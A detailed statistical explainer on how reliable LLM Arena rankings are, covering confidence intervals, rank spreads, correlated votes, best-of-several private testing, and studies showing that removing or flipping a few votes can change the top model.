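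Ties reduce these numbers a little. Arena's main mid-November leaderboard shows 4,273 votes for Carbon, and the version without ties shows 3,309, so about 23% of Carbon's votes were ties. Recorded ties add no random variation, so if the gap is 7 points with each tie counted as half a win, about 15,000 battles, including ties, would be enough.

Arena doesn't rely on direct battles alone, because Carbon and Argon have also met many of the same opponents. The published intervals reflect all of this evidence. Dividing each one by 1.96 gives standard errors of 5.1 points for Carbon and 2.6 for Argon. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

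√(5.1² + 2.6²) ≈ 5.7 points

The lead is then 1.23 standard errors, so the probability that Carbon is really ahead is about 89%, assuming all values of the true gap were equally plausible before the votes came in. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −4 to 18 points. Because Arena rounds its scores, the published 7-point gap could be anything from 6 to 8 points before rounding, which corresponds to probabilities from 85% to 92%.

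The errors in the two models' scores may not be independent. If a shared opponent's score is too high, both models' scores tend to be too high as well, and the gap between them changes little. A lucky win in a direct battle raises one score and lowers the other. A correlation of 0.3 between the errors would raise the probability to 92%, and a correlation of −0.3 would lower it to 86%.

To deserve first place, Carbon must also be better than all the other models, but this requirement barely changes the probability. If the errors are independent, Carbon has about an 88% chance of being the best model on the leaderboard.

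That probability won't rise much unless Carbon gets more votes. IT之家 listed Carbon with 4,273 votes in the week to 15 November and 4,255 two weeks later. The small fall may come from Arena removing suspicious votes. Over the same two weeks, Argon went from 20,779 votes to 28,856. Even if Argon had unlimited votes, the probability for a 7-point lead would be about 91% because of the error in Carbon's score. Carbon would need about 18,000 votes for the confidence interval to exclude zero, assuming the lead stayed at 7 points.

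On leaderboards that use only some of the votes, a lead must be much larger to be equally reliable. On one of these, Arena shows Carbon 19 points ahead of Argon, but with only 605 votes and an interval of 25 points either way. The probability that Carbon is really ahead is 91%, about the same as for the 7-point lead on the main leaderboard.

### How many places a chance error is worth

How far an error in a model's score moves its rank depends on how many other models have similar scores. Carbon would drop only to second place if its score were 10 points lower. In the middle of the table, a 10-point range covers far more models. In mid-November, Arena listed 29 models with scores from 1,475 to 1,494.

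A model with a true score of 1,485 belonged in 23rd place in that table. The ranks below are where it would appear if its measured score were at the top or bottom of a 95% confidence interval and every other score stayed the same. The interval widths come from real models with about that many votes.

| Votes | Interval | Rank if lucky | Rank if unlucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | ± 21 | 5 | 59 |
| 4,000 | ± 10 | 12 | 35 |
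| 15,000 | ± 6 | 14 | 31 |
| 45,000 | ± 4 | 17 | 28 |
| 130,000 | ± 3 | 20 | 26 |

A new model with 4,000 votes could appear 11 places too high or 12 too low through chance alone, and one model in 20 would have a larger error. Careless votes make this worse because they bring the models' true scores closer together without narrowing the confidence intervals.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was close to this position. In mid-November it ranked 24th, with a score of 1,485 from 3,995 votes. A week later it ranked 29th, with a score of 1,482 from 6,658 votes. It lost two of the five places because two new models entered above it. It lost the other three because of a change in scores of about the size expected from chance, since adding that many votes typically moves a score by about 3.5 points.

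New models can also lower a model's rank when its score doesn't change. Opus 4.6 fell from 6th to 8th that week with the same 1,503 points, because Neon and Fable 5.2 had entered above it. A week later it was 7th, still with 1,503 points, after Fable 5.2 had lost a point.

Well-established models move much less from week to week, but this is weak evidence that their scores are right, because consecutive tables mostly contain the same votes. Argon's score came from 20,779 votes in one week and 27,193 in the next, so about three quarters of the votes in the second table had already counted in the first. The additional votes would typically move the score by only 1.2 points, although its standard error was about 2.6. If chance favored a model in the early votes, its score can stay too high for a long time while changing little from week to week.

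How often Arena includes a model in battles also affects how precise its rank is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that in early 2025, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on their busiest days, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. At those rates, one model would collect about ten times as many votes as the other, and its confidence interval would be less than a third as wide. Arena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that the site shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

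### Arena's rank spread

Next to each rank, Arena publishes a rank spread, which is its version of a rank interval. Arena calculates it from the confidence intervals of all the models:

best rank = 1 + number of other models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

In the standings for 16 to 22 November, Carbon's interval runs from 1,517 to 1,537. No other model's lower end is above 1,537, so Carbon's best rank is 1. Argon and Neon have upper ends above 1,517, at 1,525 and 1,522, so Carbon's worst rank is 3. Muse Wonder's upper end is exactly 1,517, so on these rounded figures it isn't counted among the models that could rank above Carbon. Arena had published the same spread for Carbon, 1 to 3, a week earlier.

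A tiny change in one model's score can change another model's spread. A week later, Muse Wonder had gained one point, which put the upper end of its interval at 1,518. On the rounded figures, that makes Carbon's spread 1 to 4, even though Carbon's own score and interval haven't changed.

Neon's interval, from 1,504 to 1,522, overlaps those of all the other models in the top ten, so its spread is 1 to 10. Kimi K3.1 Pro's spread in mid-November was 9 to 50. This is wider than the range of 12 to 35 in the table above because Arena lets all the other models' scores vary too. To find the worst rank, it puts this model at the bottom of its interval and every other model at the top of its own.

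That would be very unlikely, so the rule is conservative for any single pair. Carbon and Neon have overlapping intervals, so Arena would describe them as tied. But Carbon leads by 14 points, and the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 0.5 to 27.5. Because this interval excludes zero, a direct test of this one pair would conclude that Carbon is ahead.

With 427 models, about 21 of the 95% confidence intervals should miss the true score even when the statistics work perfectly. A rule that tested each pair separately would make some mistakes for the same reason. Arena's rule is too strict for each pair but doesn't adjust for the number of pairs, and these two faults partly offset each other.

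### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

A more principled method is to test each pair of models and then adjust for the number of tests. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) does this with Holm's correction.

To find Carbon's worst plausible rank, the method tests whether Carbon is better than each of the other 426 models. Each test gives a p-value, the chance of a lead at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equal. The method then checks the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 0.025/426, the next at most 0.025/425, and so on, up to 0.025 for the last. When a p-value exceeds its limit, the method stops and treats that model and all the remaining ones as possibly better than Carbon.

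If the errors are independent, Carbon passes the first 423 tests easily. These are the last three:

| Opponent | Carbon's lead | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 16 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Neon | 14 | 0.021 | 0.0125 |
| Argon | 7 | 0.11 | 0.025 |

Carbon passes against Muse Wonder but fails against Neon, so the method stops with 424 models shown to be worse. Carbon's worst rank is therefore 427 − 424 = 3. The same procedure in the other direction finds no models better than Carbon, so its rank interval is 1 to 3, the same as Arena's spread. Without Holm's correction, every limit would be 0.025. Carbon would then pass against Neon too, and the interval would shrink to 1 to 2.

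Neuhof and Benjamini compared their method with the bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty. The bootstrap draws many new datasets at random from the original data, ranks the models in each one, and reports the range that contains 95% of each model's ranks. They tested both methods on simulated benchmark results for 10 or 30 models, where they knew the true ranks. When some models were tied, the bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for their method. Without ties, the bootstrap reached 98% and their method 99.9%.

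The bootstrap handles ties badly because it starts from the order in the data. Suppose ten models are exactly equal, so each could fairly hold any rank from 1 to 10. One of them will come first in the data by luck. The bootstrap draws its new datasets from the same data, so most of that model's lucky advantage carries over and it seldom ranks near the bottom. Its interval might run from 1 to 6, which wrongly rules out the other four ranks. The simulated data were not votes, so the 66% may not apply to Arena, but the same problem should arise wherever several models are nearly equal, as in places 7 to 10.

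Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their method to the 45 models with more than 2,000 battles in a public set of 140,000 Arena votes. In their table, the intervals are identical to Arena's rank spread for 23 models, wider for 21, and narrower for one. Most of the differences are small. One of the largest is for Claude Sonnet 4, whose range grows from 27–32 to 25–35. Arena's simple rule therefore seems a good approximation, though it somewhat understates the uncertainty for many models in the middle and lower parts of the table.

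The 95% guarantee applies to each model separately. It doesn't cover a model chosen because it came first, since the top model is more likely than the others to have benefited from chance.

### Several votes from one person

Because all these calculations treat votes as independent, the published intervals are too narrow if some people vote many times in a model's battles. When any two votes by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the model's win rate is larger than the standard formula gives by a factor of

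1 + ρ × (Σm² / Σm − 1)

where m is the number of votes each person cast in that model's battles. If everyone votes once, the factor is 1. Because m is squared, the people who vote most have the greatest effect.

Suppose that 100 people each cast 10 of Carbon's 4,262 votes, that everyone else voted once, and that the correlation is 0.1. That correlation would mean that Carbon's win rate varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The factor is then 1.21. Its square root is 1.1, so the interval is 10% wider, or 11 points either way instead of 10. The probability that Carbon leads Argon falls from 89% to 87%.

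If 20 people had cast 50 votes each instead, the interval would grow to about 15 points either way, and the probability would fall to 81%. Such concentrated voting is less likely on a site with hundreds of models, where even a regular voter rarely sees the same model 50 times. But the effect could be larger than these examples suggest if a person's taste applies to a whole family of models, because votes about one Gemini model would then be correlated with votes about another.

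A site can allow for this if it can tell which votes came from the same person. Its bootstrap would draw people at random, with all of their votes, instead of drawing single votes. The intervals would then reflect variation between people as well as between votes.

### The best of several equal models

If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes the one with the highest score, that score tends to be too high. This happens even when all the versions are equally good, because the winner is the one with the luckiest votes. The expected overestimate depends on the number of versions and the standard error of each score. The last column assumes 3,000 decisive votes per version, which gives a standard error of 6.3 points.

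| Equal versions tested | Expected error of the best score | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

A ten-point gain would lift a model from 23rd to 12th place in the mid-November table. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this gain because it applies to a score that wasn't selected for being high.

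Testing several models can also put a weaker model above a stronger one. Suppose one developer enters a single model with a true score of 1,505, while a rival's models all have a true score of 1,500. With 3,000 votes per model, a single entry from the rival would finish ahead about 29% of the time, and the best of ten entries about 74% of the time.

In practice the versions usually differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. If the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, the version with the highest published score will on average be 13 points better than the typical version. Its published score will be 18 points higher than the typical version's, and the other 5 points are luck. Users benefit from the 13 points because they get a better model than if the developer had picked a version at random.

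### Private tests and identical models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* brought this problem to public attention in 2025. It identified 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard from January to March of that year. Meta tested its models just before it released Llama 4, and had 16 more on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. The paper found no private models from academic laboratories. Several of its researchers worked at Cohere, which had an interest in the result because its own models were on Arena.

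*The Leaderboard Illusion* also used a simulation to estimate the gain from private testing, but its figures are inconsistent. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. For gains that large, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of only about 6 points after 3,000 votes, so nearly all of the gain would come from real differences between the versions. Arena objected that the spread used in the simulation was arbitrary and that the result had nothing to do with real votes.

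In March 2025, the same researchers tested this directly by entering the model Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling Arena that the two entries were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers presented this as the minimum a developer could gain by entering several versions.

Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. Each interval extends about 21 points either way, so the standard error of the difference is about 15 points. Two identical models with so few votes would be 17 or more points apart about 27% of the time, and their scores would differ by about 12 points on average. But the researchers are also right that a developer could publish the higher of the two scores and gain several places without improving the model.

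They also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them. A difference of 38 points would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. But a winner's lead can be partly luck, so the 38 points may overstate the true difference.

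According to Arena, choosing the best of 50 private models after 3,000 votes each raises the score by about 11 points. The table above gives 14 points, which would fall to about 12 if 23% of the votes were ties. So for equal models, Arena's estimate of the error is much more accurate than 50 or 100 points. An 11-point gain would still have been enough to move a model from 4th place to 2nd in November 2026.

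Arena also argued that the error disappears as new people vote on the released model. If Arena discards the votes from before the release, the error disappears at once. If it keeps them, an 11-point error from 3,000 votes falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and about 1 point after 27,000. In its reply, Arena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. With the old votes still included, more than half of the error would remain when Arena removed the label.

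Private testing may bring other advantages that new votes don't remove. Developers can collect prompts from Arena's users through each private model and train on them. In an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of prompts that resemble Arena's. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain could be quite different with human votes. But any such gain would come from a real change in the model's answers, so more votes wouldn't remove it.

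Luck also affects which public models reach the top, even if no developer tests anything privately. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, gives the starting scores of four leading models that entered the leaderboard that autumn. Opus 5.5 started at 1,509, Argon at 1,525, Carbon at 1,528 and Muse Wonder at 1,513. By late November all four scores had fallen by 1 to 5 points, Argon's the most. We would expect such falls if the first scores were slightly lucky, but they are weak evidence, since all four would fall one time in 16 if rises and falls were equally likely. Carbon's score has hardly changed, but Carbon has also stopped collecting the votes needed to tell whether its first score was too high.

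## When a handful of votes decides the top place

The published intervals show how far a model's score could move if Arena collected a new set of votes from the same kinds of people. Huang and colleagues tested whether a ranking depends on a few of the votes already collected. When they removed two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) in a historical Arena dataset, a different version of GPT-4 took first place.

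### The worst small subset and a typical new sample

A top place is robust at the 1% level if no removal of 1% or less of the votes can change it. This criterion covers the worst case, whereas a confidence interval describes chance variation. Huang and colleagues found that removing two well-chosen Arena votes was enough to displace the top model. When they instead removed a random 1% of the votes, 100 times over, the same model stayed first in 77% of the runs. With a random 0.1% removed, it stayed first in 97%.

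The idea comes from economics. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) found that one observation out of 16,500 determined whether small loans in Mexico seemed to raise or lower average household profit. The paper argues that such results deserve caution because the people in a study are never a perfect random sample of the people a policy will affect, since some don't answer and the world changes between the study and the policy. A company choosing a model has the same problem, because its questions are not a random sample of what people ask on Arena.

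### How to find the votes that matter

Trying every possible set of votes is out of the question. MIT's *Study* (2026), a news article about the work, gives the number of ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000 as more than 10¹⁹⁴. Huang and colleagues use a shortcut that Broderick and colleagues developed. Each vote gets a weight, which is 1 if the vote counts and 0 if it doesn't, and the Bradley-Terry fit also accepts weights in between. After one fit to all the votes, they calculate how fast the gap between two models would change as one vote's weight changed. This rate is the vote's influence, ψ. For any small set of removed votes,

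new gap ≈ old gap − sum of ψ over the removed votes

The estimate simply adds up the separate effects of removing each vote, so the most damaging set of votes is easy to find. The method sorts the votes by influence and removes those that contribute most to the leader's gap. It then refits the ranking model exactly to check whether the order has changed. To test the top place, it compares the leader with every other AI model, starting with the closest.

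The refit makes a positive result certain, and it confirmed the change of leader in all nine datasets tested. A negative result is less certain, because some votes have little effect individually but a large effect together. For the same reason, a smaller set of votes than the one found might sometimes be enough to change the leader.

The most influential votes are usually upsets. Suppose a model loses a battle that it had a 90% chance of winning. Removing that battle lowers its expected wins by 0.9 and leaves its actual wins unchanged, so the fit has to raise its strength to make the two equal again. Removing a loss to an equal opponent lowers its expected wins by only 0.5. If p is the model's predicted chance of winning the lost battle, its strength rises by about

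p / I, where I = Σ p(1 − p)

and the sum runs over all the model's battles. (The full calculation also lets the opponents' strengths adjust.) For a model with 2,000 decisive votes, I is around 400. Removing a loss to the weak opponent then raises its score by about 0.39 points, and removing a loss to an equal raises it by 0.22.

### Results on nine datasets

The table shows how many results Huang and colleagues had to remove to change which model ranked first. MT-bench has 80 questions designed to tell models apart. Fifty-eight experts, mostly graduate students, compared the models' answers.

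| Dataset | Who or what decided | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Final score | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena, text | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena, images | Voters | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Arena, web development | Voters | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | Voters | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
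| Men's tennis | Final score | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MIT gives a different count for the experts on MT-bench, 83 of 2,575, which is also about 3%.

Rankings based on AI verdicts were not clearly more or less fragile than those based on human votes. On Arena's text questions, changing the top place took fewer removals with human votes, but changing which models made the top three took fewer with AI verdicts. On MT-bench, the AI-judged ranking was more fragile throughout.

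The basketball result is the most informative because nobody votes on who won a game, so a ranking can be fragile without any careless voting. Huang and colleagues suggest that the best teams, like the best models, are very close in strength.

They attribute MT-bench's greater robustness to its expert judges and carefully designed questions. Part of the difference, however, comes from the number of models compared. MT-bench had only six, so the average model took part in a third of all comparisons, while the Arena dataset had 64, and the average one took part in 3%. With the same score gap and the same kinds of opponents, changing the top order on MT-bench would take about ten times as large a share of the data as on Arena. It took about 800 times as large a share, so the gap at the top must also have been much wider. Better judging may have helped widen it, but the two datasets compare different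 models, so they can't show by how much.

### The two votes

In both of the votes that changed first place on Arena, a version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model. In one battle, a person asked how to make Python classes that others could install with the tool pip. GPT-4 gave a step-by-step guide with code, while Vicuna-13b gave a short outline that broke off partway. In the other, a student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4 suggested projects such as a compiler and a memory allocator, while StripedHyena-Nous-7B listed chatbots and recommendation systems, many of which have little to do with C++.

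Huang and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about which GPT-4 version lost these battles. The losing version must have been the runner-up, since removing a model's losses can only help its ranking.

The researchers asked GPT-5.1 to rate how clearly the answers in each pair differed, on a scale where 5 means one is clearly better. It rated the two pairs 4.5 and 5, and favoured GPT-4's answer both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT that the voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better.

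These votes were probably mistakes, but we should expect any votes selected by this method to look like mistakes, because it selects upsets without taking the content of the answers into account. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of votes might have had the same effect, so the top place may not have depended on these two people in particular. The leader will also have lost some battles to weak models, and removing those would have widened its lead.

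### Adding and flipping votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the method to added and reversed votes. By the same arithmetic, removing a loss raises a model's strength by p/I, adding a win raises it by (1 − p)/I, and turning a loss into a win raises it by the sum of the two, 1/I. Reversing a vote between the top two models changes the gap between them by twice that amount, because it raises one model and lowers the other.

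The table shows how many changes it took to replace the top model. When adding votes, the researchers could choose both the pair and the winner, and they stopped at 5% of the data.

| Dataset | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text, voters | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, text, AI judge | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| NBA basketball | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| Arena, images | 50 | 25 | Not reached |
| Arena, web development | 179 | 12 | Not reached |
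| MT-bench, experts | 92 | 46 | Not reached |

Their search needed five removals on the Arena text votes, while Huang and colleagues needed two. Treating ties differently could change the gap between the models, but it wouldn't explain why the basketball figure rose from 17 to 24, since basketball games have no ties. The exact counts evidently depend on details of the fit and the search.

They also give the influence formula without the extra factor of p(1 − p) in Huang and colleagues' paper. That factor would make a loss to an equally strong model matter more than a loss to a weak one. It is probably a misprint, because the standard derivation doesn't produce it and the two votes were losses to weak models.

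The number of votes needed to change a leaderboard varies greatly by rank. Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes to change which models were in Arena's top three, three votes to change the top five, and only one to change the top ten or top twenty. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found the top three hardest to change, which took up to about 120 added votes. The likely reason is that the gap between third and fourth place happened to be wide.

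Reversing a few votes barely changes the ranking as a whole. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order. After the 30 most damaging reversals on the Arena votes, tau was still about 0.985, which means that only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models had changed order. Thirty random reversals left tau close to 1.

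Removing a whole model had a larger effect. Removing the most influential model and all its battles, which made up 6.2% of the data, changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by ten places.

### What fragility adds to a small score gap

One objection to these findings is that the researchers deliberately removed the votes that would change the ranking most, which would not happen by accident. Another is that readers who check the intervals already know the top two models are tied.

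Huang and colleagues' random removals support the second reply. Removing a random 1% of the votes typically moves a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error. The leader changed in 23% of their runs, as we would expect if its lead were about 0.07 standard errors. With a lead that small, there is only about a 53% chance that the first model is really better than the second, and we can see this without finding two special votes.

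The number of votes that must be removed to change first place also grows with the leader's margin over the next model. When Huang and colleagues took the second-place model out of the data, the leader's next rival was further behind, and changing first place required removing 38 votes. When they took out the models in second to fifth place, it required removing 63.

They also tested the best ranks from Arena's rank spread, which let several models tie for first place. Removing 29 Arena votes still changed the result, but only by adding one more model to the tie. This can happen under any rule with a sharp cut-off if a model is just outside it.

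Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models had to end up with its whole interval above the other's. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, this took removing 19 votes or reversing 12. By the formula above, so few changes could separate the intervals only if at least one of the models had no more than a few hundred votes, or if the intervals were too narrow to begin with.

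The share of votes removed can be a misleading measure of fragility. Slides for *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, by Huang, Shen and colleagues, cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data overturns it. For the Arena dataset, 1% is about 575 votes. A model that won 70% of 2,000 battles has only 600 losses. Removing 575 of them would leave it almost undefeated, so hardly any lead could pass this test.

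In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Argon by 7 points. Removing roughly 100 of Carbon's wins, about 0.001% of the 9.2 million votes on that leaderboard, would erase the lead. By this measure, Carbon's lead is three times as fragile as the GPT-4 lead, although it has an 89% chance of being real, compared with 53% for the GPT-4 lead. Most of the 9.2 million votes compare other models and have almost no effect on the gap between Carbon and Argon.

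Even when a leaderboard has a great many votes, its order can depend on a small share of them, and confidence intervals don't measure this fragility. Suppose one model leads another by 20 points and each has 2,000 decisive votes. Removing 50 to 90 of the lower model's losses would reverse the order, depending on how strong the opponents were. With 200,000 votes each, the lead would be 16 standard errors, leaving no statistical doubt, but removing the same share of the lower model's votes, about 3% to 5%, would still reverse it. If that share of voters used the site for something most buyers don't need, the order could be wrong for those buyers. Broderick and colleagues show that, in general, this kind of sensitivity doesn't disappear with more data.

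Even so, a reader could learn much the same from the score gap, since a 20-point lead means winning only 52.9% of battles. In economics, even a large estimated effect can depend on a few observations, because one household with an enormous profit can outweigh thousands of others. A vote is at most one win or one loss, so it can have a large effect only if a model has very few battles, or if few battles connect it to the other models.

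Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, developed a test of whether the most influential subset of a dataset has more influence than chance would predict. They work out how large the greatest influence should be in ordinary samples and compare it with the observed influence. When the data have no extreme values, very large influence should be rare. Their test covers only linear regression, so it can't yet answer this question for votes. But the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that strong models will sometimes lose to weak ones, so two such losses among 57,477 votes are not surprising.

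The method is more useful as a security check, where the worst case matters because a cheat who can recognise a model chooses which votes to cast. Oyarhoseini and colleagues simulated a cheat who sees a stream of battles and decides each result. Using influence scores, the cheat needed about 74 votes on average to move a model across a chosen rank, compared with 92 using an earlier method.

### Confidence ratings, better prompts and reviewers

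Huang and colleagues propose three remedies but tested none of them. One is to ask voters how confident they are and give confident votes more weight. The memory study suggests the gain would be small. Weighting votes by its flip rates for strong and slight preferences (0.15 and 0.29) would improve precision about as much as collecting 5% more votes. Weighting also wouldn't help when a confident voter clicks the wrong button.

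Another proposal is to filter out prompts that don't separate the models, or to send specialised prompts to people who know the subject. Sending prompts to experts should reduce mistakes without changing the questions. Filtering would widen the gaps between models, but partly by changing what the leaderboard measures. Without the prompts about films, for example, GPT-4's early lead over Llama 2 70B would look larger and more robust, but someone who wants film recommendations would learn less from it. Separate rankings for different kinds of prompt avoid this loss of information.

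Huang and colleagues also suggest having reviewers check the crowd's judgments. This could catch votes like the two for Vicuna and StripedHyena, but the choice of votes to review matters a great deal. If reviewers check only the votes that keep the runner-up out of first place, they will correct its unlucky losses and leave the leader's alone. Checking every upset would treat the leader and runner-up fairly but still favour strong models over weak ones, because reviewers could cancel only results that went against the ranking. Reviewing a random sample avoids both problems and would also show how common mistakes are.

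Oyarhoseini and colleagues recommend treating fragility as a reason to report a result cautiously, delay an update or collect more votes where they are most needed. On the Arena data, 25 well-chosen extra battles reduced a measure of the total uncertainty by about 1%, far more than random ones did. Choosing battles this way works well for models with few votes, but it would do little for two leaders a point apart, since confirming a one-point lead takes nearly a million direct battles. A site can show the two as tied long before it collects that many.
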